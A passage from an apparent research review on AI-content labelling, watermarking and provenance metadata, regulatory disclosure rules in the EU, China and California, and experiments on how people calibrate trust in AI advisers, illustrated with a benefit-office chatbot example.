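Here w is the weight readers give to the label. Suppose that, judging by content alone, they would believe 80% of true posts and 50% of false ones. Suppose also that they think AI content is right 60% of the time and that w is 0.25. Belief in true posts then falls to 75% and belief in false ones rises to 52.5%, so discernment, the gap between the two, drops from 30 points to 22.5. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the example shows how a single label could lower belief in true posts while raising belief in false ones.

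The most hopeful finding is that disclosing AI use can lead people to check sources more often. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, a one-line disclosure increased checking without lowering trust, while a detailed disclosure increased checking more but lowered trust. In interviews, however, readers indicated that they checked mainly because a topic interested them. The increase in checking also conflicts with Hebbel-Seeger's small podcast experiment, in which people who knew that AI was involved reported less need to check.

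### Content without a label

Labels may also affect belief in unlabeled content. If the benefit office labels its chat replies but not its letters, the claimant may conclude that a person wrote her letter.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which people found unmarked items more credible when other items carried warnings about disputed claims, even if they had been told how the warnings worked. This is called the implied truth effect. An AI label is a weaker signal than a fact-checker's warning, so its effect may be smaller.

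The same paper describes an experiment with identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Describing profiles as AI-written lowered trust in them only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Participants seem to have judged the supposedly AI-written profiles against the supposedly human ones, so labelling only some profiles as AI-written may lower trust in them in a way that labelling all of them would not. The experiment does not establish that the supposedly human profiles gained trust.

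Nakano's experiment hints that they can. Some readers who were told that a text contained no AI writing thought more highly of its author, although AI had written it. But a missing label is more ambiguous than an explicit assurance. Among the participants in Gallegos's experiment who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

People also tend to guess that content is human-made. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), participants who judged thousands of unlabelled posts leaned that way, and had most trouble recognising AI in text-only social media posts. They believed and shared posts less when they suspected AI, but they may have suspected AI because they already doubted the post. For news, one of the main reasons they gave for their guess was whether the content seemed true.

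Readers who rely on quality to spot AI text would miss the most convincing examples. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analyzed 863 critical Amazon reviews and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow, formulaic writing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tended to credit the art they liked to humans, whatever its real source. If readers treat text the same way, they are more likely to attribute a clear, confident letter to a careful caseworker than they are a clumsy letter, even if the clear letter gives the wrong deadline.

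### The incentive to stay silent

If unlabelled work looks human and labelled work loses trust, authors have a reason not to disclose. Against this, Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments found that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the use of AI. An author who cares only about keeping trust does better on average by staying silent if:

chance of exposure < trust lost by disclosing ÷ trust lost through exposure

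If disclosure reduces a client's trust by 18% and exposure reduces it by 30%, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 60%. Exposure is often unlikely, because most people are poor at recognising AI text. Dibia cites six experiments in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50 to 52% of the time, about as well as guessing. People who use language models every day can do much better. Dibia also describes research on self-published fiction in which books with large amounts of apparently AI-written text sold well, and none disclosed it.

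The calculation leaves out honesty, professional rules and the harm to readers, which are all good reasons to disclose. But it suggests that much AI content will go unlabeled when labels are voluntary. Authors who check their work carefully may be more willing to disclose than those who paste in whatever the model produces. Readers would then trust careful authors less than careless ones.

Schilke and Reimann think that strict enforcement of a disclosure rule could help by making exposure more likely. They also expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes normal, since their explanation starts with people finding it unusual. If that happens, authors will lose less trust by disclosing AI use, but a label will also be a weaker warning to readers.

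### Labels in different channels

Testing whether a trusted channel cancels the effect of an AI label requires showing the same text, with and without the same label, in at least two channels, such as a news site and a chatbot. Very few experiments have done this, and none of the studies described here did. Li and Aral, for example, changed the layout and the statement about AI together.

Other experiments combined labels with different kinds of content. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) tested political and non-political news on 207 people. Participants found AI less credible as a source for both, but the label made them less willing to share news only when it was political. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* found no sign that labels worked differently across news, health, travel and jokes. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues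 (2025) paired a news article with an agency photo or an AI image, with or without a credit or label, and found that demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little.

In Wang's experiment, the labeled article lost credibility even though it looked like BBC News, so a trusted-looking page does not always cancel a label's effect completely. The experiment had no group that saw the article on an unfamiliar site, so it cannot show whether the BBC layout reduced the loss. The layout could also have increased it, if readers expect journalists to write the BBC's articles and feel let down when ChatGPT wrote one.

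In Ibrahim's experiment, by contrast, a plain AI banner had no detectable effect on how objective or trustworthy people found a chatbot. The most likely reason is that people using a chatbot already know they are reading AI text, while people reading a news page usually assume a human wrote it. If so, labels would change belief most on pages, letters and documents, where readers don't expect AI text. But Wang's participants judged an article in 2024 and Ibrahim's judged a chatbot's advice about their own lives in 2026, so the comparison is only suggestive.

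A direct test would measure whether the label's effect differs between the two channels:

difference = (labelled page − unlabelled page) − (labelled chat − unlabelled chat)

If the label lowered belief by 0.2 standard deviations on the page and not at all in the chat, researchers would need about 800 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to include false statements to learn whether the label helps people catch errors in either channel.

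## Whether a disclosure reaches people in each channel

An AI label can affect belief only if it is still attached when someone reads or hears the content. Most labels appear in the window of the tool that wrote the text, and people often copy the text elsewhere without the label. Software can hide more durable marks in the file or the wording, but people find them only if they look. EU rules do not solve this problem, because they rarely require a notice in a private letter, whose reader may not know that AI was involved. They do require one in most chatbots, where users usually know already that they are dealing with AI.

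### What happens to one labelled answer

Suppose the benefit office's chatbot answers a claimant in about 200 words, including the sentence "You have one month from the date of the decision to ask for a review." The words "AI-generated answer" appear above the reply, and the claimant can download it as a PDF. The chatbot uses both kinds of disclosure that the law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes: labelling, which is a visible notice, and marking, which is an embedded signal that software can detect.

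The PDF carries one mark in its metadata, the information stored in a file alongside its content. The leading standard for these marks comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA record lists statements about the file, such as which AI system produced it and how it was later edited. The record also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the content, and its maker signs it with a secret key. Software can later recalculate the hash and check the signature, and this check fails if someone has altered the content or the record. If someone has removed the record, the PDF looks like a file that never had one.

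A valid record shows where content came from, not whether it is true. The deadline could be wrong in a correctly signed PDF.

The chatbot can also hide a watermark in its choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to pick from one half. The text reads normally, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. In unmarked text, about half of the words will be favoured by chance. For a text of n words, of which g are favoured, the detector calculates how far the count exceeds chance:

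z = (g − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

If 150 of the reply's 200 words are favoured, z is about 7, a score that unmarked text would practically never reach. The sentence about the deadline has only 15 words. If 11 of them are favoured, z is 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked sentences would score at least as high. The detector can identify the watermark in the whole reply but not in the sentence that matters most to the claimant. A plain statement of a deadline also leaves the model few words to choose from, which weakens the watermark further.

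The claimant first has her phone read the reply aloud. The phone may skip the label if it is part of the chat window rather than the reply. She cannot hear the metadata or the watermark in the wording. A synthetic voice can carry its own watermark, but only software can detect either watermark. Only a spoken notice would reach her, and someone who came into the room halfway through would miss it.

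She then pastes the reply into an email to a housing adviser. Copying picks up only the text she selects, so the label above the reply is probably left out, and the metadata stays in the PDF. The watermark in the wording survives because the words are the same, but to detect it the adviser would need a reason to suspect AI and access to the right detector. A screenshot, which LITRG recommends keeping, would preserve the label if it was in the frame.

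When the adviser prints the email for the case file, the printout keeps only the visible text, without any data stored alongside it. The watermark is still in the words, but someone would have to scan or retype them to test for it.

Finally, a colleague uses another AI tool to condense the file into a 200-word briefing. Suppose the tool keeps 40 of the chatbot's words, 30 of them favoured, and writes 160 new ones, half of them favoured by chance. The briefing then has 110 favoured words and z falls to 1.4. About 9% of unmarked texts would score at least that high. The new tool may add its own mark, but that would show only that AI wrote the briefing. The colleague still wouldn't know that the deadline came from a chatbot rather than the office's published rules.

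| Disclosure | Read aloud | Pasted into an email | Printed from the email | Summarised by another tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the chat window | Often skipped | Lost unless copied too | Lost | Lost |
| Statement inside the reply | Heard | Kept if selected | Kept | Kept only if the tool repeats it |
| Spoken notice | Heard once | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Signed metadata in the PDF | Not heard | Lost unless she attaches the PDF | Lost | Lost |
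| Watermark in the words | Not heard | Kept, but invisible | Kept, but needs scanning | Mostly lost |

A sentence in the reply stating that AI wrote it is the simplest disclosure and the one people are most likely to see or hear along this route. It protects against accidental loss, but it is also the easiest disclosure to delete, so it does not stop anyone who wants to hide where the text came from.

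A company can instead log its chatbot's output, or a fingerprint of it, and let others check later whether a text matches. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, described this as a fallback in the EU's plans for content such as text, where metadata and watermarks may both be unreliable. Logging would still work after the adviser prints the reply, provided the wording has not changed much. But the company has to keep a record of what its chatbot told people, which is a privacy risk when the subject is somebody's benefit claim.

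### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI. These companies must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form software can read. Organisations that use AI must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes and some published AI-generated text. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

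These three duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed only the duty to mark output. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these obligations apply in different channels. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

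A chatbot needs a notice unless its artificial nature is obvious, and the guidelines interpret that exception narrowly. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI. A voice assistant should identify itself in words at the start. A distinctive tone can help but is not enough on its own.

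The disclosure rules are looser when a person handles the AI system's output before it reaches the recipient. If a caseworker properly reviews an AI-written reply and sends it, the office does not have to tell the claimant that AI was involved. The duty to announce an AI interaction does not cover autocomplete, although people who accept its suggestions seldom notice their slant. The labelling rule for published text does not cover a letter to one person, because that counts as correspondence. But if an AI agent emails the claimant by itself, it has to disclose that it is an AI.

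An AI-written letter about the review deadline can therefore legally arrive without a label, although the evidence on belief suggests that readers might learn most from a label on such a letter.

For some of these letters, a separate duty will require the office to tell people if it used a high-risk AI system to make or help make a decision about them. The omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including those used to assess benefit claims, until 2 December 2027. The notice will cover the use of AI in the decision, not in writing the letter.

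If the office publishes AI-written guidance about reviews on its website, it must label the guidance as AI-generated because the text concerns a matter of public interest. The guidance is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Under the European Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject and check the facts, not just correct the spelling. If an AI tool changes the substance after the reviewer has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

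This exemption makes sense if labels are meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text. But readers who see no label may conclude that a person wrote the text, when the law requires only that a person check it.

The duty to embed marks also depends on how much the AI system changes the text. Summarising or substantially rewriting a text requires a mark, but correcting its grammar or translating it does not. A newspaper that publishes an AI summary of a journalist's article must label the summary unless an editor has reviewed it. That labelling rule does not apply to a summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because the summary is not published.

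Article 50 places few duties on people who only pass AI content on. A claimant who forwards a chatbot's reply for private reasons has none. Platforms and broadcasters that carry other people's AI content don't have to keep its marks and labels, though the Commission encourages them to.

### The code of practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way to comply with the rules on marking and labelling. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in June 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral are among the companies that signed the part on marking (European Commission, 2026).

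The code combines signed metadata with hidden watermarks, so that one may survive if the other is lost. IPTC (2026), a body that sets technical standards for news media, concludes that only C2PA currently meets the code's requirements for metadata, although the code does not name it. IPTC also notes that no existing technology meets all four of the AI Act's criteria for marking and detection: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and compatibility across companies.

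The housing adviser would not know which company's model had written the reply, so checking it might mean trying one detector after another. Companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors or to add a public signpost to their content that shows which detector to use. Either change will make checking easier for people who are already suspicious, but it won't alert anyone else.

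The code also asks signatories to keep existing metadata when their systems transform marked content, as far as technically feasible. That could help at the summarising step if the colleague gave the second tool the original PDF, but a scan of a printed email has no metadata to keep.

### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. Under them, if a service lets people download, copy or export content that needs a visible label, it must include the label in the file. A user can ask for an unlabelled version, but the service must then explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months.

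California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. An October 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The act applies to images, video and audio but not to text, so it would cover a synthetic voice reading a message aloud but not the same message written on a screen.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
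| Audio | Voice assistants identify themselves in words; generated audio carries a hidden mark | A spoken or rhythmic notice, or one in the interface, plus metadata | A hidden mark, and the option for users to add a noticeable one |
| Text | A machine-readable mark; a visible label on some published text | A label in or near the text for chatbots and tools that write like a person, plus metadata | Not covered |
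| Human-edited content | No visible label on published text after a proper review by someone responsible | No general exemption for human review | No general exemption for human editing of covered media |
| Content passed on by others | Platforms encouraged to keep marks | Platforms check metadata and add labels; users declare AI content they publish | Large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly remove it, from 1 January 2027 |

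Regulators disagree about whether people will understand a sound used as an AI disclosure. China accepts a rhythm as a notice, and its technical standard uses one that spells "AI" in Morse code. Few listeners are likely to recognise it without being taught it, which supports the European view that a sound alone is not enough.

China also gives platforms more to do than the EU does. If the metadata shows that AI made a post, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, or the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must label the post as possibly or suspectedly AI-generated. This can restore a label that was lost before the content reached the platform, but it doesn't help with email or paper.

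### Whether people notice

People may overlook a notice that is in front of them. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered the label, but they were paid to take part and saw it throughout the chat. In everyday searches, few of Agarwal and Sen's volunteers noticed when AI Overviews disappeared. If people can overlook the loss of a whole paragraph at the top of a page, they can probably overlook a small label. People are therefore likely to remember labels more often in an experiment than in daily life.

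Conversation may make some disclosures easier to notice. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, asked 1,811 people to imagine choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp, some heard a recorded phone call between a customer and the restaurant, and some had both. The hygiene grade was A, B, C or missing. On the page, a missing grade appeared as a dash or the words "Not Reported by Owner". In the call, an employee said the restaurant had no grade or refused to share it.

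People who heard the call were much less willing to eat at a restaurant with no grade than people who saw the page. They were also more likely to remember whether there had been a grade, and to mention it when explaining their choice. A pause before the refusal put them off further. People held the missing grade against the restaurant less when they had both the call and the page than when they had only the call.

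In a second experiment, 905 people saw the Yelp page, heard a recorded conversation with Google Assistant, or read screenshots of a chat with it. The missing grade again deterred people more in both kinds of conversation than on the page, so the effect did not depend on hearing a voice. A third experiment, about hiring a dog walker, found the same effect when the information was identical across formats.

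These results seem to contradict Gaiser and Utz's finding that listeners do not mind when a spoken answer names no source. The results probably differ because nobody in Gaiser and Utz's experiments drew attention to the missing source. In Gurney's conversations, someone announced that the grade was missing, and refusing to answer a direct question sounds deliberate. Gurney and colleagues think people reacted so strongly because they wondered why anyone would withhold the information.

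This suggests that an AI disclosure may have more effect in the conversation than in a banner around it. If the claimant asks who wrote the answer and the chatbot replies that AI did and nobody checked it, she may give that more weight than the same words at the top of the window. But nobody in these experiments saw an AI label, and AI authorship may not give people as obvious a reason for suspicion as a restaurant hiding its hygiene grade. Gurney and colleagues also collected the data for the first two experiments in 2017 and 2019, before people were used to chatbots that could answer almost anything.

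People can see a notice and still misunderstand it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with images and videos. Provenance information, which describes where the media came from and how it had been edited, often made people doubt deceptive posts, as intended. When that information was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest posts.

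Participants confused whether they could trust the record with whether they could trust the content. A broken signature may mean only that a program saved the file incorrectly, and a false statement can carry a valid signature. The experiment is good evidence that people misread such displays, but it used pictures and video. Someone reading a signed PDF from a benefit office might make the opposite mistake and take a valid signature as proof that the deadline it gives is right.

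### When to give the notice

Telling people once, at the start, interrupts them least. This suits speech particularly well because a spoken notice, unlike a visible label, takes extra time. At 150 words a minute, the sentence about the deadline takes six seconds. Saying "An AI system wrote this answer" before every reply would make this one 2.4 seconds, or 40%, longer. The European Commission thinks a single prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough.

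An opening notice doesn't work when people forget it, arrive after it or receive the content from somebody else. An adviser who is sent a reply pasted from a chatbot, for example, never saw the start of the chat. The Commission expects chatbots to repeat the notice where mistakes or misunderstandings are more harmful, including in legal help, health advice and complaint handling, and when users include children or elderly people. A benefit office's chatbot would often meet these conditions. GOV.UK Chat's designers moved their warning from the start page into the chat.

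A label on every item reaches people who join late, and a label within the text can be copied along with it. Labeling every item also helps readers who become suspicious and want to know where a sentence came from, even if they ignored the label on many earlier replies.

Most people will probably ignore an AI label. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of no longer seeing notices that are always there. Research on computer security warnings suggests that this habit forms fast. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them warnings repeatedly. Activity in areas that process images dropped sharply after the second viewing, but less so for warnings whose appearance kept changing. Brain scans do not measure whether people would obey a warning. An AI label is also less alarming than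 a notice about a virus, which should, if anything, make it easier to ignore.

A label that looks different each time may attract more attention but take longer to understand. The EU offers a standard set of icons because people recognise a familiar sign faster.

The third choice is to show the notice when someone is about to act. If the claimant taps a button to save the deadline in her calendar, the app could tell her that the date came from an AI answer and display the date from her decision letter beside it. She would see the message rarely, so she would be less likely to get used to it, and she could check the date immediately. Similarly, the Commission expects AI agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

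The evidence for this choice is limited, and some of it is discouraging. The pop-up notices that Röttger and colleagues tested did not lead writers to edit more, though the notices described a general tendency and did not point to a particular sentence. A notice that shows the correct date next to a wrong one gives people something definite to compare, but none of the experiments described here tested that kind of notice.

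An office can use this method only if it knows when people decide. A claimant who believes she has a month to respond may put the letter in a drawer, where an on-screen warning can't reach her. The office would have to put the warning next to the deadline in both the chat and the letter. Software can easily find dates and sums of money and add the warning automatically, but it will miss other errors, such as a reply that leaves out the right to make a late request.

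## Matching trust to accuracy

A claimant who sees a warning beside a deadline learns that the date could be wrong, but not how likely that is. She has good reason to believe the date if the benefit office's chatbot gets 99 dates in 100 right, but not if it gets only 60 right. Researchers have to measure belief and accuracy on the same scale to find out whether people believe a channel too much or too little, and few experiments on channels have done so.

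### The calibration gap

For any channel, the calibration gap is:

calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

People trust a channel too much when the gap is positive and too little when it is negative. Suppose an office gives the same 100 answers in writing and by voice, and 80 are right. On average, readers put the chance that an answer is right at 82% and listeners at 88%, so the gap is 2 percentage points for readers and 8 for listeners.

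A small gap does not show that people can recognise errors. The invented figures below split the same averages into confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones. They also include a warning that lowers listeners' confidence by 8 points, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average | Calibration gap | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
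| Reading | 85% | 70% | 82% | 2 points | 15 points |
| Listening | 89% | 84% | 88% | 8 points | 5 points |
| Listening after the warning | 81% | 76% | 80% | 0 points | 5 points |

The warning closes the gap completely, yet listeners are still much worse than readers at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An average can also hide mistakes that cancel out. Imagine someone who is 100% confident in half of the answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in the other half, of which 90% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the gap is zero. Researchers therefore often group answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

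expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × size of the difference between confidence and accuracy in the group)

This person's error is 30 points.

The main experiments on voice and conversation don't provide either figure, because participants rated credibility from 1 to 7, and a rating of 5.66 is not a probability. Lavnikevich's small thesis comes closest, because its participants were told that half of the answers were wrong. If believing an answer counts as full confidence in it, the gaps were about 15 points for readers and 18 for listeners.

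### When a channel is good evidence

It is reasonable to trust a channel if true claims get through it more easily than false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the right amount of trust:

chance that a published claim is true = (t × a) ÷ (t × a + (1 − t) × b)

Here t is the share of claims that are true before anyone checks them, a is the share of true claims that pass the check, and b is the share of false claims that pass. Suppose half of the claims in an office's draft letters are true, and its editors pass 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Then about 90% of the claims in the finished letters are true (0.475 ÷ 0.525).

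Now suppose the office lets an AI system write the letters and stops checking them, so that 60% of false claims get through. The chance that a claim in a letter is true drops to 0.475 ÷ 0.775, or about 61%. Because the letters look the same as before, readers can't tell that the editing has stopped. A reader who still gives them 90% confidence, a sensible habit after years of edited letters, has a calibration gap of 29 points.

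The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of a to b, which was 9.5 with editors and is about 1.6 without them. If a feature of a channel is equally common with true and false claims, the ratio is 1 and the feature is not evidence either way. For example, a synthetic voice reads out every answer, right or wrong, so listeners would be mistaken to trust an answer more because of the voice alone. They could still reasonably prefer one voice assistant to another if it had a better record.

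Readers can also count the same evidence more than once. A letterhead, a signature and a formal layout may all come from a single check by one editor. A reader who treated them as three separate checks would multiply the odds by 9.5 three times and end up more than 99.8% confident, when only 90% confidence was justified.

The example is pessimistic about AI because it assumes that half of the draft claims are false. If 90% of them were true, the unchecked letters would be about 93% accurate, and readers who kept their old 90% confidence would be slightly too cautious. Losing the editors leads to overtrust only if the drafts are not accurate enough to make up for the lost checking. Readers can't see either number, so they depend on the office to measure both.

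### Learning from an adviser's record

People might learn how far to trust a channel from its past answers. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence in each answer. They were right about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had answered. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

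In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% adopted the adviser's answer when the adviser had always been right, 80% when its record was mixed, and 61% when it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made almost no difference.

In the first two experiments, the participant was unsure of the answer to the fifth question. The third, with 420 students, was a harder test of the adviser's influence because the student had answered the fifth question correctly, with average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

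| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied far more on an adviser that had been accurate than on one that had been inaccurate. Without feedback, 48% of students gave up a correct answer because of an adviser that had been wrong every time. That was 10 percentage points more than with the accurate adviser, but the difference could be due to chance.

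The 67% of students who followed the adviser all ended up with a wrong answer, even though they had correctly learned that it was reliable. Their choice was understandable, because 45% of the answers that participants across the experiments gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An adviser with a perfect record could seem a better guide than their own certainty. People can use an accurate record to judge how much to trust an adviser on average, but not to identify which of its answers are wrong.

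Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, but the hints contained no arguments, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the channel. On the study's main measure, a good record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations. This suggests that students learned how often the adviser was right rather than developing a special trust by talking to it.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all 263 decision-makers received feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% adopted the AI's answer and 50% adopted the human's. By the fifth question, 90% adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right, but only 55% did if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues, who had expected trust to build gradually, conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see mistakes.

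Participants sometimes noticed errors without becoming more sceptical of the adviser. In the second experiment, they rated the accurate adviser as wrong less often than the inaccurate one (3.0 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), but followed both equally. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions switched to 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. With hints, they did not favour the right answers (25% against 32%), presumably because they had no argument to examine. Yet students who had resisted the wrong adviser's earlier answers trusted its last answer as much as the others trusted the right adviser's.

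This discernment also depended on how sure people were initially. Across the experiments combined, participants who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. For those who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People usually consult a chatbot about things they are not sure of, so they are more like the less confident participants.

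The experiments exaggerate some features of ordinary use. The AI models were told to argue for false answers, while a benefit office's chatbot would normally make mistakes by accident and mix them with right answers. Participants earned nothing for being right, whereas a claimant whose home is at stake might be more careful. All five exchanges also took place in one session.

### Channels that give no feedback

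Immediate, reliable feedback is rare outside the laboratory. A smart speaker's weather forecast comes close, because the listener finds out within a day whether it rained. A claimant who hears the wrong deadline for requesting a review may learn of the error weeks later, when the office rejects her request. Even then, she may blame the rules or her own memory. If she never requests a review, she may never find out.

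Channels also differ in whether people connect an error with its source. A chat window keeps the question and answer together, so a user can check what the chatbot wrote. A caseworker who accepts an autocomplete suggestion may later remember the sentence as her own, and so learn nothing about the tool when someone complains about it. The reader of a printed letter can complain to the office, but the next person to get a similar letter does not hear about the complaint.

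Even with perfect feedback, one person would learn very little about a chatbot's accuracy from a few questions. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, someone who asks five questions has a 59% chance of seeing no errors (0.9⁵). At 80% accuracy, the chance is still 33%. The advisers in the experiments were far easier to tell apart than two real products would be.

An organisation sees thousands of answers, so it can learn more about their accuracy than an individual can. It can publish an overall accuracy figure, as the Government Digital Service does with 90% for GOV.UK Chat, and it can break that figure down by topic. It can also contact people who received an answer that later proved wrong, which would prevent some harm and provide feedback in channels that otherwise have none.

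### What models know and what people think they know

When a language model chooses an answer, it assigns a probability to each option, which researchers can treat as the model's confidence in that option. These probabilities contain information about the model's reliability that its wording often hides. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with the judgments of 301 American participants. The participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence.

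The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The three models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' explanations scored about 0.6.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the study's design probably enlarged this error. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a model to perform as well as usual would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. This matters less for the comparison of discrimination, because people and models faced the same questions.

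In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and whether an answer began with words such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People were less confident when the wording was less certain and more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A printed report has room for long explanations, while a smart speaker usually gives short answers, so a report might gain credibility through length alone.

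The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but no participant received matched wording throughout, so it is unclear how people would respond to a system that always used it.

Matched wording improved discrimination but did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know what to replace it with. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A claimant who learns that a chatbot's answer is uncertain is better off, provided that she can phone the office for the correct one.

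The models in these experiments are now old, but confidence signals still have limits. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews these signals on realistic factual questions and finds scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same measure of discrimination. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its right answers. A chatbot that expressed doubt based on such a signal would often sound unsure when it was right.

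### Which remedies improve discernment

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence themselves from those that teach them how reliable the system is. Either kind should reduce reliance on wrong answers without reducing reliance on right ones, but many do not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports mixed results, with several remedies having no effect or a harmful one.

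Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured reliance, but few measured whether people had become suspicious of an answer or had checked it. This makes the results hard to interpret, because people who rely less on an AI system after a warning may be examining its answers more carefully or just avoiding it.

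#### Warnings and marks of uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies. Their 400 participants answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images, with advice from a language model. Some saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, some saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was high, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

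On the reasoning questions, only the disclaimer reliably improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Highlighting and implied answers helped people resist bad advice, but people also seemed to use good advice less. On the estimation task, no remedy improved the balance, and highlighting made people reluctant to adopt the model's estimate fully. Li and Aral likewise found that marking doubtful statements in search answers lowered trust.

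The disclaimer's success is surprising because Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They cite a trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. One good result on one of two tasks is not enough evidence to recommend a disclaimer everywhere. However, a warning about errors is more informative than a label that only names AI as the author.

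Specific warnings look more useful. The review describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read about where an AI system tended to fail were better at spotting its errors and relied on it more appropriately, across three kinds of task. A benefit office could tell users that its chatbot usually gets time limits right but often leaves out exceptions, though it would first have to test the chatbot thoroughly enough to know this.

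#### Explanations and sources

An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, highlighted in Blanchard's review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

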